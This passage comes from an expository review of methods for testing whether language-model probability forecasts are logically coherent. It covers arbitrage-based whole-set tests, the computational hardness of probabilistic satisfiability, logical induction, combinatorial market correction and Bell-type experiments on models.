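Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns because they could define events whose logical relations were certain. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, making 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The four ranges for the next day's return had boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviation.

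The model gave probabilities for the 14 events, each in a separate session. If its answers are coherent, its probabilities for three of the four ranges determine the other 11.

They collected 365,100 responses from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which now have successors. Of these responses, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They used it for the detailed experiments partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. OpenAI had also released it before the first test date, so its training data could not contain the outcomes.

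GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for no more than 0.00005 of the profit.

The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994, so in a typical set of 14 answers, at least one had to change by about 20 percentage points before any distribution could fit them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the corresponding change was about 0.2 points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

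Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, and averaging its answers reduced the profit only modestly.

To show that the test works before outcomes are known, Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years after the original dates, conditional on the company still being listed. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077.

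### Adding questions about two stocks or several days

In the next experiment, GPT-OSS-120B received the returns of both stocks for a date. It gave probabilities for the 14 events for each stock and for the 16 combinations of one range for stock A and one for stock B.

The two groups of 14 events have no logical connection with each other, so the profit from all 28 is the larger of the two stocks' separate profits. The 16 combinations of the two stocks' ranges connect the groups. For example, the probabilities of the four combinations in which stock A is in its lowest range must add up to the probability that stock A is in that range. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, with a confidence interval from 0.0020 to 0.0030.

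Questions about combinations of returns on different days also raised it. These sets covered up to four days, which gives up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 atoms. Forecasts of different lengths are harder to compare because each question's introduction mentioned how many days the forecasts covered. That wording alone seemed to affect coherence, even when the question was only about the next day.

Since a larger set can never yield a smaller profit, some of the increase might have come from asking more questions. Andrews and Sarkar tested this by comparing sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. Each set contained the four ranges for one stock and four combinations. A "linked" set included all four combinations for one range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. A "dispersed" set included one combination from each range, so this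 constraint did not apply. The average profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets (confidence interval 0.00081 to 0.0012).

They did the same with two days. Here a linked set split one range for the first day's return into two cases, depending on whether the second day's return fell in the same range. The probabilities of the two cases had to add up to the probability of the first day's range. The average profit was 0.0021 higher in linked sets (confidence interval 0.0019 to 0.0023). Sets with closer logical relations therefore showed more incoherence, even with the same number of questions.

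### How the questions are asked

Changing the prompt often changed the result more than adding new events did. The table shows how each change affected the profit on the 14 next-day events.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Include how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the past returns in each range, then use judgment | Much higher |
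| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and include a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

Irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes raised the profit, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The profit rose most when the person said they felt optimistic, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% raised the profit.

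Even if optimism about a stock is weak evidence that it will rise, that would justify a consistent shift in all the forecasts, not probabilities that contradict one another.

When the model saw all 14 questions together, its forecasts were only about as incoherent as rounding would make them. It could evidently produce coherent forecasts for this set, but usually didn't when asked each question separately. Separate questions better match ordinary use, where different people ask related questions in different conversations. The other results therefore still matter, but a coherence score depends on how the questions were asked as well as on the model.

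### What small checks would have found

The experiment is good evidence that language models give incoherent forecasts. It is weaker evidence that testers need the whole set to notice.

Andrews and Sarkar work through a violation involving only three forecasts, in which the probabilities of a return in each of two neighbouring ranges add up to less than the probability of a return in one or the other. Paleka and colleagues' But check covers this kind of case, since it compares the probabilities of two events that can't both happen with the probability that one of them does. The violation would pass their check because their formula gives a profit of only about 0.0009, below their threshold of 0.01. But that threshold reflects how much error they chose to tolerate, and a lower one could detect the contradiction without the other 11 forecasts.

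For the basic set of 14 events, exact checks on two or three forecasts at a time can detect every incoherence. Suppose the probabilities of each event and its complement add up to 1, and the probability of each two-range event equals the sum of the probabilities of its two ranges. The lowest two ranges make up one event and the highest two make up its complement, so the probabilities of the four ranges add up to 1. They therefore form a joint distribution, and the other ten forecasts agree with it because they pass the same checks.

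The whole-set test can still measure the size of the incoherence more accurately. Suppose a model gives 0.26 to each of four ranges, 0.5 to every pair of ranges and 0.75 to every three. A bettor who can use only three forecasts can guarantee a profit of at most 0.0067 per unit staked. A bettor who can use the whole set can sell a quarter of a unit on each range and guarantee 0.01. The small checks therefore detect the incoherence but understate its size by a third.

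In the experiment with two stocks, checks on up to four forecasts can miss violations of some relations. A model could give 0.25 to each range for each stock and 0.06 to each of the 16 combinations. Any four of these forecasts are coherent. But the four combinations for any one range add up to 0.24 instead of 0.25, which a tester can see only by checking all five forecasts together. By contrast, the sum that the linked sets add for two days involves only three forecasts.

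Andrews and Sarkar do not report how much of the incoherence they found would have been missed by small checks. To find out, they could run the same linear program with the bettor limited to four events and compare the result with the profit from the whole set. Dragonevskiy defines the profit for every such limit, but his experiments measure it only for limits of two and three claims. The higher profits in the linked sets show that models have trouble with closely related questions, but not that local checks would have missed it.

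A test that uses every relation also requires every relation to be correct. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example in which a tester forgets one of the possible answers to a question. The test then flags a predictor that is both coherent and perfectly calibrated. Leaving out a doubtful relation is safer, because doing so can lower the measured incoherence but never raise it. Mistaken relations were not a concern for the stock returns, but they would be for hundreds of questions written in ordinary language, where a single mistake could invalidate the score for the whole set.

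### Andrews's wider argument

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes a more general case for complete tests. Decision theorists have proved many representation theorems of the form "behaviour satisfies these conditions if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it". The "if" half makes the conditions useful as checks, because no such objective could explain behaviour that breaks one of them. The "only if" half guarantees that the list of conditions is complete. If a model's answers satisfy all of them, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is irrational in the theorem's sense.

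His first example is de Finetti's theorem, where the explanation is a probability distribution. His second is a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat about choices between bundles of goods. If someone buys one bundle when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. Afriat's condition is, roughly, that no chain of such preferences leads to a contradiction. Here too, checking only a few choices at a time can miss a contradiction. Someone might choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even though no two of these choices conflict. If the condition holds for chains of every length, some utility function, a numerical ranking of the bundles, can explain every purchase.

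His third example, from Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together. A person divides a budget between claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as one that pays only if it rains. Their condition holds exactly when all the choices could be explained by one set of probabilities and one utility function that never favours risk for its own sake. A model that does not act on the probabilities it states might pass separate tests of its probabilities and its preferences but fail this one.

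In each case, a tester can generate as many questions as needed and calculate a penalty without knowing any correct answers. Andrews suggests using the penalties in training as well as evaluation. A developer would only have to require that a model's probabilities or preferences fit together, not decide what they should be. Andrews also suggests having a second model search for questions that expose contradictions. He would also ask the same question in several wordings and penalize the model being tested if its answers disagree.

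He says that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs or goals, so developers would need other ways to judge and train it. They would also have to choose which standard of rationality to apply. Standard expected utility theory, for example, treats a preference for known risks over unknown ones as a mistake, but some people might want an AI system to be cautious in this way.

The guarantee also covers only the questions the tester asked. With only five of the six forecasts about the bills, the linear program would return a profit of zero. A whole-set test is complete for the forecasts it includes, but these are always a small part of the forecasts someone could ask the model for.

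## The view that full coherence is too much to ask

Thirty yes/no questions with no logical connection have 2 to the power 30 atoms, or 1,073,741,824. The linear program that Andrews and Sarkar use has one column for each atom, so writing it out for these questions would take more than a billion columns. Ten more such questions would multiply that number by 1,024. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that no human or machine with limited time could be fully coherent. They would ask only that a forecaster's probabilities be coherent within limited sets of questions, or close to coherent overall.

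The number of atoms is not a problem by itself. If a forecaster gives only a probability for each of the 30 unconnected events, the forecasts are always coherent, because a distribution that treats the events as independent fits them. The difficulty begins when the forecaster also answers questions that combine events. Thirty events form 435 pairs, so a forecaster who also gives the probability that both events in each pair will happen has stated 465 probabilities. The tester has to find out whether any distribution over a billion atoms fits all of them.

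### Probabilistic satisfiability

Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. Given a list of logical statements and a probability for each, the task is to decide whether one distribution could give every statement its probability. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) begins with an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has a probability of 0.3, then "if A, then B" can't have a probability of 0.6. The statement is false whenever A happens without B, which must have a probability of at least 0.5, so the statement's probability is at most 0.5.

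*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example with three events. A doctor suspects that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. If the doctor is right, patients have an average of at least two of these genes. But three rates of 60% give an average of only 1.8, so the hypothesis conflicts with the data. As with the three bills, checking two at a time doesn't expose the conflict. The hypothesis implies that every patient has at least one of any two genes, which fits the 60% rates if 20% of patients have both, 40% have only the first and 40% have only the second.

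Every coherent set of probabilities has a short proof that it is coherent. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if n stated probabilities are coherent, they fit a distribution that gives weight to at most n + 1 atoms. Each atom can be described by a list of n + 1 numbers, with a 0 or 1 for each statement and an extra 1 because the atom's weight counts towards the total. More than n + 1 such lists can't be linearly independent, so if a distribution uses more atoms than that, weight can be shifted among them without changing the total or any stated probability. The shift can continue until one atom has no weight left, and the process can be repeated until at most n + 1 atoms remain.

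For example, two unconnected events with probabilities of 0.5 fit a distribution that gives 0.25 to each of the four atoms. Each event's probability stays at 0.5 if we take equal weight from the two atoms in which only one event happens and split it equally between "both" and "neither". Once all of that weight has moved, "both" and "neither" have 0.5 each and the other two atoms have none.

If the 465 forecasts about 30 events are coherent, they fit a distribution over at most 466 of the billion atoms. Anyone who has the list of atoms and weights can check it with simple arithmetic, but finding the list is hard.

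Problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs belong to a class called NP. Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every case of it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved this. Part of the result follows from the case in which every probability is 1, because the question is then whether all the statements can be true together, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

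Georgakopoulos and colleagues also proved that the problem remains NP-complete when no statement involves more than two events, although this case is easy without probabilities. Their proof uses a colouring puzzle in which each point in a network must be red, green or blue, and no two linked points may have the same colour. They turn the puzzle into forecasts by giving each colour a probability of 1/3 at each point, and by ruling out two colours at the same point and the same colour at both ends of a link.

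Each point's three colours exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so if a distribution fits these forecasts, every point has exactly one colour in every atom with positive weight. Each of those atoms is therefore a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, any solution and the two others made by rotating its colours form a distribution that fits the forecasts when each has weight 1/3. The forecasts are therefore coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle has no solution for four points that are all linked to one another, although the forecasts about any three of them are coherent.

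This hardness is also a problem for anyone hoping to guarantee coherence with small checks. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) contains a proof about forecasts on statements that combine two or more events. No list of linear conditions can guarantee coherence for all such forecasts if the list's length grows only as a fixed power of the number of events, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. All the checks on up to four forecasts at a time, or even up to ten, would form such a list.

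### Logical facts that nobody has worked out

Philosophers have a different reason for doubting that anyone can be coherent. Full coherence requires a person to respect every logical relation between statements, including those nobody has noticed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible atom, and a coherent person must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit and gives 7 a probability of 10% is incoherent, but 10% seems like the right answer.

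The betting argument for coherence has the same weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book, a set of bets with a guaranteed profit, just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. In that case, the profit shows only that the bookmaker has done more mathematics.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard that would let a person give A a higher probability than B until they have proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues call his approach similar in spirit to theirs but unsatisfactory, because it does not settle what someone should believe before finding the proof, when they may already suspect that the statements are related.

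In a 2004 paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, the logician Haim Gaifman treated coherence as relative to a limited set of sentences. On this view, people consider a finite set of sentences at a time, and their probabilities have to fit together only within that set. The forecasts about the three bills would meet this standard for someone considering one pair of bills at a time, but not for someone considering all six forecasts together.

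The strictness of this standard therefore depends largely on who chooses the set. If the tester chooses it, the standard is about as strict as the whole-set test, at least when the relations between the questions are obvious. If the set is whatever the forecaster is considering, a language model that answers each question in a separate session can hardly fail, since it considers only one question at a time. But people who use the model's forecasts together would still have contradictory numbers.

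Julia Staffel, who co-wrote *Updating Incoherent Credences*, keeps full coherence as an ideal. In her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*, she argues that people who can't reach the ideal still benefit from getting closer to it in the right way. This position fits easily with a whole-set test, as long as the test measures distance from coherence instead of giving a pass or fail. The arbitrage profit against the worst model that Andrews and Sarkar tested was about 95 times the profit against the best.

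### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a precise standard for reasoners who can't work out every logical fact. They imagine a market that sets a price each day for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process publishes more and more theorems. Traders see the prices and place orders, but the time they take to compute their orders for day n can grow only as a fixed power of n.

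The measure of a trader's performance is its net worth under every assignment of true and false that is still compatible with the published theorems. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit as time goes on. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the theorem is published, then gains 50 cents every day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from statements that are never settled. Suppose a published theorem shows that at least one of two statements is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each together cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

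De Finetti's standard forbids any Dutch book, however hard it is to find. A logical inductor only has to withstand traders with limited computing time, and it may lose money to them as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such a market. They required each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices, so a trader who would buy at one price and sell at another does neither at some price in between. The program combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain.

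The prices of a logical inductor become coherent in the limit. Each price must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The final prices must also obey the laws of probability. For example, if two statements can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" must approach the sum of their prices. If a gap remained, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive side every day.

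Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. A market could give 100% to both "this program will output 0" and "this program will output 1" until the program finished running, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors do better. Suppose a computer can quickly list an endless series of groups of seven statements, with exactly three true statements in each group. A logical inductor learns to make the prices in each new group add up to about 3, even when working out which three are true would take far longer.

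But the market doesn't have to learn this by any particular date. A trader who bets against a wrong total makes only a limited profit each time, so the market can get the total wrong any finite number of times. Changing all the prices on a finite number of days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor, so the standard can't be used to judge the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical".

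A tester with 15,000 forecasts from a language model can't use this standard to score them, but the reasoning behind it is more useful. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, if an efficient method can find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use that method to make money. We should therefore expect a reasoner with limited time to learn the patterns that take little computation to find. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 is one of the easiest to find.

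### Testing large sets without listing every atom

A tester who chooses the questions can keep the number of atoms small, as Andrews and Sarkar did. Some large sets are also easy to check because of their structure. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast method for statements that each involve at most two events, if the connections between events form a tree, with no closed loop.

For other large sets, they suggested column generation. Since a coherent set needs only n + 1 atoms, a computer doesn't have to store a column for every atom. It can start with a few, find the best solution that uses only those, and then search for another atom that would improve it.

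Readers can work through Finger's version by hand for the doctor's three genes. It starts with four combinations: no genes, gene 1 only, genes 1 and 2, and all three. Weights of 0.4 on "no genes" and 0.6 on "all three" match the finding that each gene occurs in 60% of patients. But the doctor's hypothesis rules out patients with no genes, so the program tries to reduce the weight on forbidden combinations from 0.4 to zero.

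Adding "genes 1 and 3" and "genes 2 and 3" allows a better solution, with 0.3 on each pair of genes and only 0.1 on "no genes". The program then uses this solution to calculate which other combinations would help. Only combinations with fewer than two genes would, and the hypothesis forbids all of those. The forbidden weight therefore can't fall below 0.1, so the program reports that the hypothesis and the data are incompatible. It proves this without examining every combination individually, which is much more important when there are a billion combinations than when there are eight.

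Finding a new atom is itself NP-hard in the worst case, but often manageable in practice. *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* reports exact solutions in reasonable time for problems with up to 140 variables and 300 clauses. A full list for 140 variables would contain about 10^42 atoms. Klinov and Parsia, who extended column generation to a richer logical language, reported that earlier methods had solved problems with 800 to 1,000 formulas.

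Small checks can speed up this work. *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) combines rules for small sets of statements with a linear program for the whole set. The rules quickly narrow the ranges of possible probabilities, which helps the linear program finish sooner. The linear program can then confirm whether the ranges are as narrow as possible. The combined method also justifies its answer step by step, which would help a tester explain why a model's forecasts had failed.

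However, the number of forecasts alone doesn't determine how long a test will take. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, a later paper with the same main title as the 1988 one, Finger and De Bona generated random problems with 40 variables and only four stated probabilities. Nearly all the problems were coherent when there were few logical constraints per variable, and nearly all were incoherent when there were many. The change came at around four constraints per variable, where the hardest problems were concentrated. When they raised the number of stated probabilities to six, one of their two methods became almost too slow to use on these problems. The other, a form of column generation, performed much better.

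The results for 140 variables or 1,000 formulas are encouraging because real forecasting questions are not random, and most have simpler logical connections than the test problems. But Finger and De Bona noted that earlier programs had rarely, if ever, been applied to practical problems, so the results don't show how well the same methods would work on a large set of questions about politics or the economy.

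### Correcting the forecasts of large groups

Researchers who combine human forecasts have faced the same problem of size. Each person's forecasts may be incoherent, and different people may answer different questions. In 2008 Joel Predd and colleagues published a method that divides the forecasts into small overlapping groups to avoid working with the whole set. It replaces the probabilities in one group with the nearest coherent ones, moves to the next group, and repeats the process until the probabilities settle. In 2011 Guanchun Wang and colleagues used a version that gave more weight to people who seemed more credible. They applied it to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election.

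Suppose a group gives 0.6 to A, 0.6 to "not A" and 0.4 to B, and that A implies B. Correcting A and "not A" so that they add up to 1 changes both to 0.5. A is now more probable than B, so the next correction changes A and B to 0.45. A and "not A" then add up to only 0.95, and correcting them again gives 0.475 and 0.525. With repeated corrections, the numbers approach 0.467 for A and B and 0.533 for "not A". These values are coherent, and each step involved only two forecasts.

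This procedure can correct only the contradictions that appear within its groups. If each group consisted of two of the three bills and their conjunction, every group would already be coherent, so the procedure would change nothing. For forecasts like these, "approximately coherent" means only that they satisfy the checks someone chose to include.

The correction also depends on how distance is measured. Hess and Levine show this for combining several estimates of the same event. One version of their penalty gives the ordinary average, so estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.7. Swapping the two probabilities in the penalty gives the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds here are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so their geometric mean is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Both answers are coherent, so coherence doesn't determine which is better.

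### A basketball market with 2 to the power 63 outcomes

Prediction market operators have a practical reason to remove incoherence, because it lets traders profit without knowing anything about the events. In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016), Kroer, Dudík and colleagues tried to remove every such opportunity from a very large market.

Kroer and colleagues used data from Predictalot, which Yahoo ran for the 2010 US men's college basketball tournament. With 64 teams and 63 games, the tournament had about 9 quintillion (2^63) possible outcomes. People could bet, for example, that Duke would win exactly three games or that Duke would win more games than Cornell. They replayed 63,689 of the bets under three pricing systems. The first priced each group of bets separately. The second corrected the prices whenever they violated a fixed list of linear conditions,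 much like a set of local checks. The third also used integer programming to look for remaining arbitrage.

An integer program is like a linear program, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Here each variable is 1 if a bet pays out and 0 if it doesn't, and a few rules can describe all the valid atoms without listing them. For example, Duke's number of wins must be exactly one of the numbers from 0 to 6, and so must Cornell's. The two teams also can't both win five or more games, because they would meet in the fifth round if both won their first four. These three rules describe all 45 possible combinations of the two teams' results.

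The program keeps a list of the atoms it has found and calculates which mixture of them is closest to the current prices. It then solves an integer program to find another atom that would bring the mixture closer, adds it to the list, and repeats. This is essentially column generation. The mixture is always coherent, so its distance from the prices is an upper limit on how incoherent they are, even if the program doesn't finish. The same calculation gives a lower limit, though this may be zero at first. A tester could therefore report a range for the incoherence of a set of forecasts too large to solve exactly.

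Kroer and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each full correction on a standard workstation. None finished until 45 games had been played, when 18 games and 262,144 possible outcomes remained. Before then, the system could use integer programming to identify bets that the completed games had already settled, but otherwise it did little better than the fixed list of conditions.

Kroer and colleagues measured accuracy by the logarithm of the probability that the market gave to what happened. Once the full corrections began to finish, the full method improved the median score over the fixed list by 38% across the tournament variables and by 9% across the bets that people had bought. Over the whole tournament, including the long period without full corrections, the median improvements were only 3.3% and 2.2%.

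These results give some support to both sides. The fixed list of conditions left errors that the full method could correct, but the full method was too slow for most of the games. However, a market has to update its prices while people are trading, whereas someone evaluating a language model can let the program run for days. Computers and integer programming software have also improved since 2016.

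### The worst case and ordinary forecasts

NP-completeness means that no known method is fast for every possible set of questions. A particular set of 14 or even 465 forecasts may still be easy to test, and NP-completeness is no reason to skip the test when a computer can finish it in a second.

It also concerns the difficulty of checking whether a given list of probabilities is coherent, which is different from the difficulty of producing a coherent list. Suppose a forecaster writes down 1,000 possible futures and gives them weights that add up to 1. To answer a question, the forecaster adds up the weights of the futures in which the event happens. All the answers come from the same distribution, so they are coherent however many questions there are. Paleka and colleagues imagined an ideal forecaster that simulates the world many times. It would be exactly coherent if it used the same runs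 for every question.

Such a forecaster would have other faults. Its futures might be unrealistic, and it would give a probability of zero to any event that didn't happen in one of its 1,000 futures. It would also struggle with mathematics, since it couldn't tell whether a future in which the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 is possible. The claim that no limited reasoner can be fully coherent is therefore convincing for logical facts that are hard to work out, but much less so for elections, share prices and parliamentary votes, where the logical relations between questions are usually easy to see.

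A lack of computing power also doesn't seem to explain the failures researchers have found in language models. GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when it answered the questions about a stock separately than when it saw them together, but with only four atoms, the calculation was easy in both cases. In separate sessions, the model could not see its other answers, and it did not reliably arrive at the same distribution each time.

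The difficulty of the general problem also doesn't excuse the errors o1-mini and GPT-5.1 made in the probabilities they gave for an event and its opposite. Errors of this kind are among the easiest to find.

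## The view that logical coherence is the wrong target

The views described so far differ on how many forecasts a test should cover and how strict it should be, but they all judge forecasts by the laws of probability. Two arguments challenge this standard. A company that sells forecasting argues that the laws are too weak, because they allow combinations of forecasts that no sensible person would believe. Other researchers argue that a language model's answers depend so much on context that it may have no single set of probabilities to test.

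### Coherent forecasts that make no sense

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an AI agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of Russia invading Austria at 7%. Austria is one of those countries, so the second probability must be no higher than the first, as is the case here. A joint distribution fits both forecasts, with 7% on an invasion of Austria, 1% on an invasion of other countries in the group but not Austria, and 92% on no invasion of any of them. The forecasts would therefore pass both the local checks and the whole-set test.

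But the two forecasts imply that if Russia invades such a country, there is a 0.07 / 0.08 = 87.5% chance that it invades Austria, which doesn't border Russia. FutureSearch suggests raising the first forecast a little and lowering the second a lot. Forecasts of 8.5% and 0.5%, for instance, would reduce the implied probability to about 6%.

FutureSearch says the best AI agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright, though it gives no failure rates. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 still made simple errors in 2026, even with access to news searches. FutureSearch's agents may be more careful, since they spend several minutes on each forecast and read dozens of pages.

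A logical check could also expose the problem with the Austria forecast if the tester asked one more question. Suppose the tester asks for the chance that Russia invades Austria, given that it invades some European country other than Ukraine, and the agent answers 5%. Under the Cond check that Paleka and colleagues use, the probability that Russia invades Austria must then be 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, not 7%. The agent's common-sense answer contradicts its earlier forecasts, and a check on only three forecasts reveals this. If the agent answered 87.5% instead, its forecasts would be coherent, and only someone with outside knowledge could object. The tester also has to think of the right question, which is harder with hundreds of forecasts than with two.

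### A model that reviews the forecasts

FutureSearch uses a language model to find and repair implausible combinations of forecasts. Its benchmark, BTF-3, has about 1,900 questions with known outcomes, which forecasting agents research in a frozen copy of the web so they can't look up the answers. The reviewing model works through an agent's forecasts in date order. It groups related questions into themes, assesses each theme, and changes the forecasts that don't fit its assessment. Each change can draw only on questions the agent could have seen by the forecast's date.

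The measure of inconsistency is the total size of these changes in percentage points, divided by the number of questions. Changing the forecasts about Russia from 8% and 7% to 8.5% and 0.5% would be a total change of 0.5 + 6.5 = 7 points, or 3.5 per question. The actual results for nine agents ranged from 0.96 points per question for one built on Claude Opus 5 to 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5. The company reports that the more consistent agents tended to be more accurate.

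Unlike the arbitrage profit, this measure depends on the reviewer's opinions. Anyone who runs Andrews and Sarkar's linear program on the same forecasts gets the same profit, but another reviewer might find different things implausible. An agent that shared the reviewer's mistakes would need few changes, while one with an unusual but correct view might need many. In eight cases, the reviewer also settled on one number but recorded another, usually just the first digit of the number it had chosen. FutureSearch corrected these errors afterwards.

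FutureSearch argues that if each forecast is reasonable on its own, the set is unlikely to be consistent but wrong, because the forecasts would all have to be wrong in a coordinated way. However, a single bad assumption could produce coordinated errors. An agent that overestimated the risk of a recession might also overestimate unemployment and bankruptcies, and its forecasts would fit together well. A reviewer with the same assumption would not correct them.

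The company also acknowledges that an agent that answered 50% to everything would be "perfectly consistent and useless". But by the standard of the company's own example, this agent would be inconsistent, because giving 50% to both questions about Russia implies that any invasion of another European country would be certain to include Austria. A reviewer would presumably object to this because of what it knows about Europe, not because of how the forecasts relate to each other. The measure therefore mixes consistency with the reviewer's judgment of what is likely.

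FutureSearch designed both the benchmark and the review, and it has a commercial interest in showing that they work. Repeating the review with models from several developers would show how much the scores depend on the reviewer.

### Bell-type experiments on language models

The argument from context questions the assumption that a model has one probability for each event. If the model's answer changes with the rest of the prompt, there may be no such number. Some researchers have used Bell-type inequalities to look for this dependence.

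Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini a test that members of the group had earlier given to 81 people. The test has two questions about animals (horse or bear, and tiger or cat) and two about sounds (growls or whinnies, and snorts or meows). The model sees one question of each kind and picks the combination of animal and sound that is the best example of "the animal acts". Given horse or bear and growls or whinnies, it might pick "the horse whinnies".

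The first option in each question counts as +1 and the second as −1. The researchers multiplied the two numbers for each answer and averaged the products for each of the four pairs of questions. They added three of the averages and subtracted the fourth, for horse or bear with growls or whinnies. If one joint distribution covered all four questions, the result would have to be between −2 and 2.

| Who answered | Result |
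|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 |
| ChatGPT, 81 times, with instructions to use imagination and creativity | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT, 81 times, without those instructions | 3.09 |
| Gemini, 81 times, with instructions to use imagination and creativity | 2.12 |
| Gemini, 81 times, without those instructions | 4 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini, each guided through the questions in a conversation | 4 |

Aerts and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, violate Boole's conditions of possible experience, and that words combine in a way that resembles quantum entanglement. But Sienicki (2026) points out in a comment on their work that quantum theory allows a maximum of about 2.83. A result of 4 therefore can't be evidence of especially strong quantum entanglement.

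Another, much simpler way to score 4 is to always pick the most natural sentence. Someone doing this would choose "the horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows", picking the tiger when growling is an option and the cat when meowing is. These answers give averages of −1, 1, 1 and 1, and subtracting the first from the sum of the others gives 4.

### When one question changes the answer to another

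Dzhafarov and Kujala (2012), in *On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities*, raised this objection to the original results from human participants. The sounds on offer clearly affected the choice of animal. Participants chose the cat over the tiger 13.5% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but 76.6% of the time with snorts and meows.

In forecasting terms, the answers are not pairwise consistent, so no joint distribution can fit them. A tester can see this by comparing two numbers. The Bell-type inequality adds nothing to this check, and *Stochastic Unrelatedness, Couplings, and Contextuality* (2015) explains that it can't be derived when the answers shift in this way.

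ChatGPT's answers shifted too. These are its results with the instructions to be creative, calculated from the frequencies that Aerts and colleagues report.

| Answer | How often ChatGPT chose it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 54.3% with growls or whinnies; 66.7% with snorts or meows | 12.4 points |
| Tiger | 61.7% with growls or whinnies; 14.8% with snorts or meows | 46.9 points |
| Growls | 48.2% with horse or bear; 100% with tiger or cat | 51.8 points |
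| Snorts | 95.1% with horse or bear; 18.5% with tiger or cat | 76.6 points |

The answers may also conflict in ways that shifts like these don't explain. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) describe a test for this in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*. They treat the answers to a question in two different contexts as two separate variables, and calculate how often these must differ to account for the shift. They then check whether a joint distribution exists in which the variables differ no more often than that. If none exists, the shifts can't fully explain the answers, and they call the answers contextual.

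For four questions arranged as in the animal test, the answers are contextual only if

S − 2 − (the sum of the four shifts) > 0.

S is the largest total the four averages can give after reversing the signs of one or three of them. The shifts are measured on a scale from −1 to +1, so each is twice the change in probability. For ChatGPT, the corrected value is 2.246 − 2 − 3.754 = −3.508, so the shifts are far more than enough to explain the result. One of the published frequencies for ChatGPT without the creative instructions conflicts with the average calculated from it, but the corrected value is well below zero whichever is right. For the 81 people, Dzhafarov and colleagues calculated −3.357.

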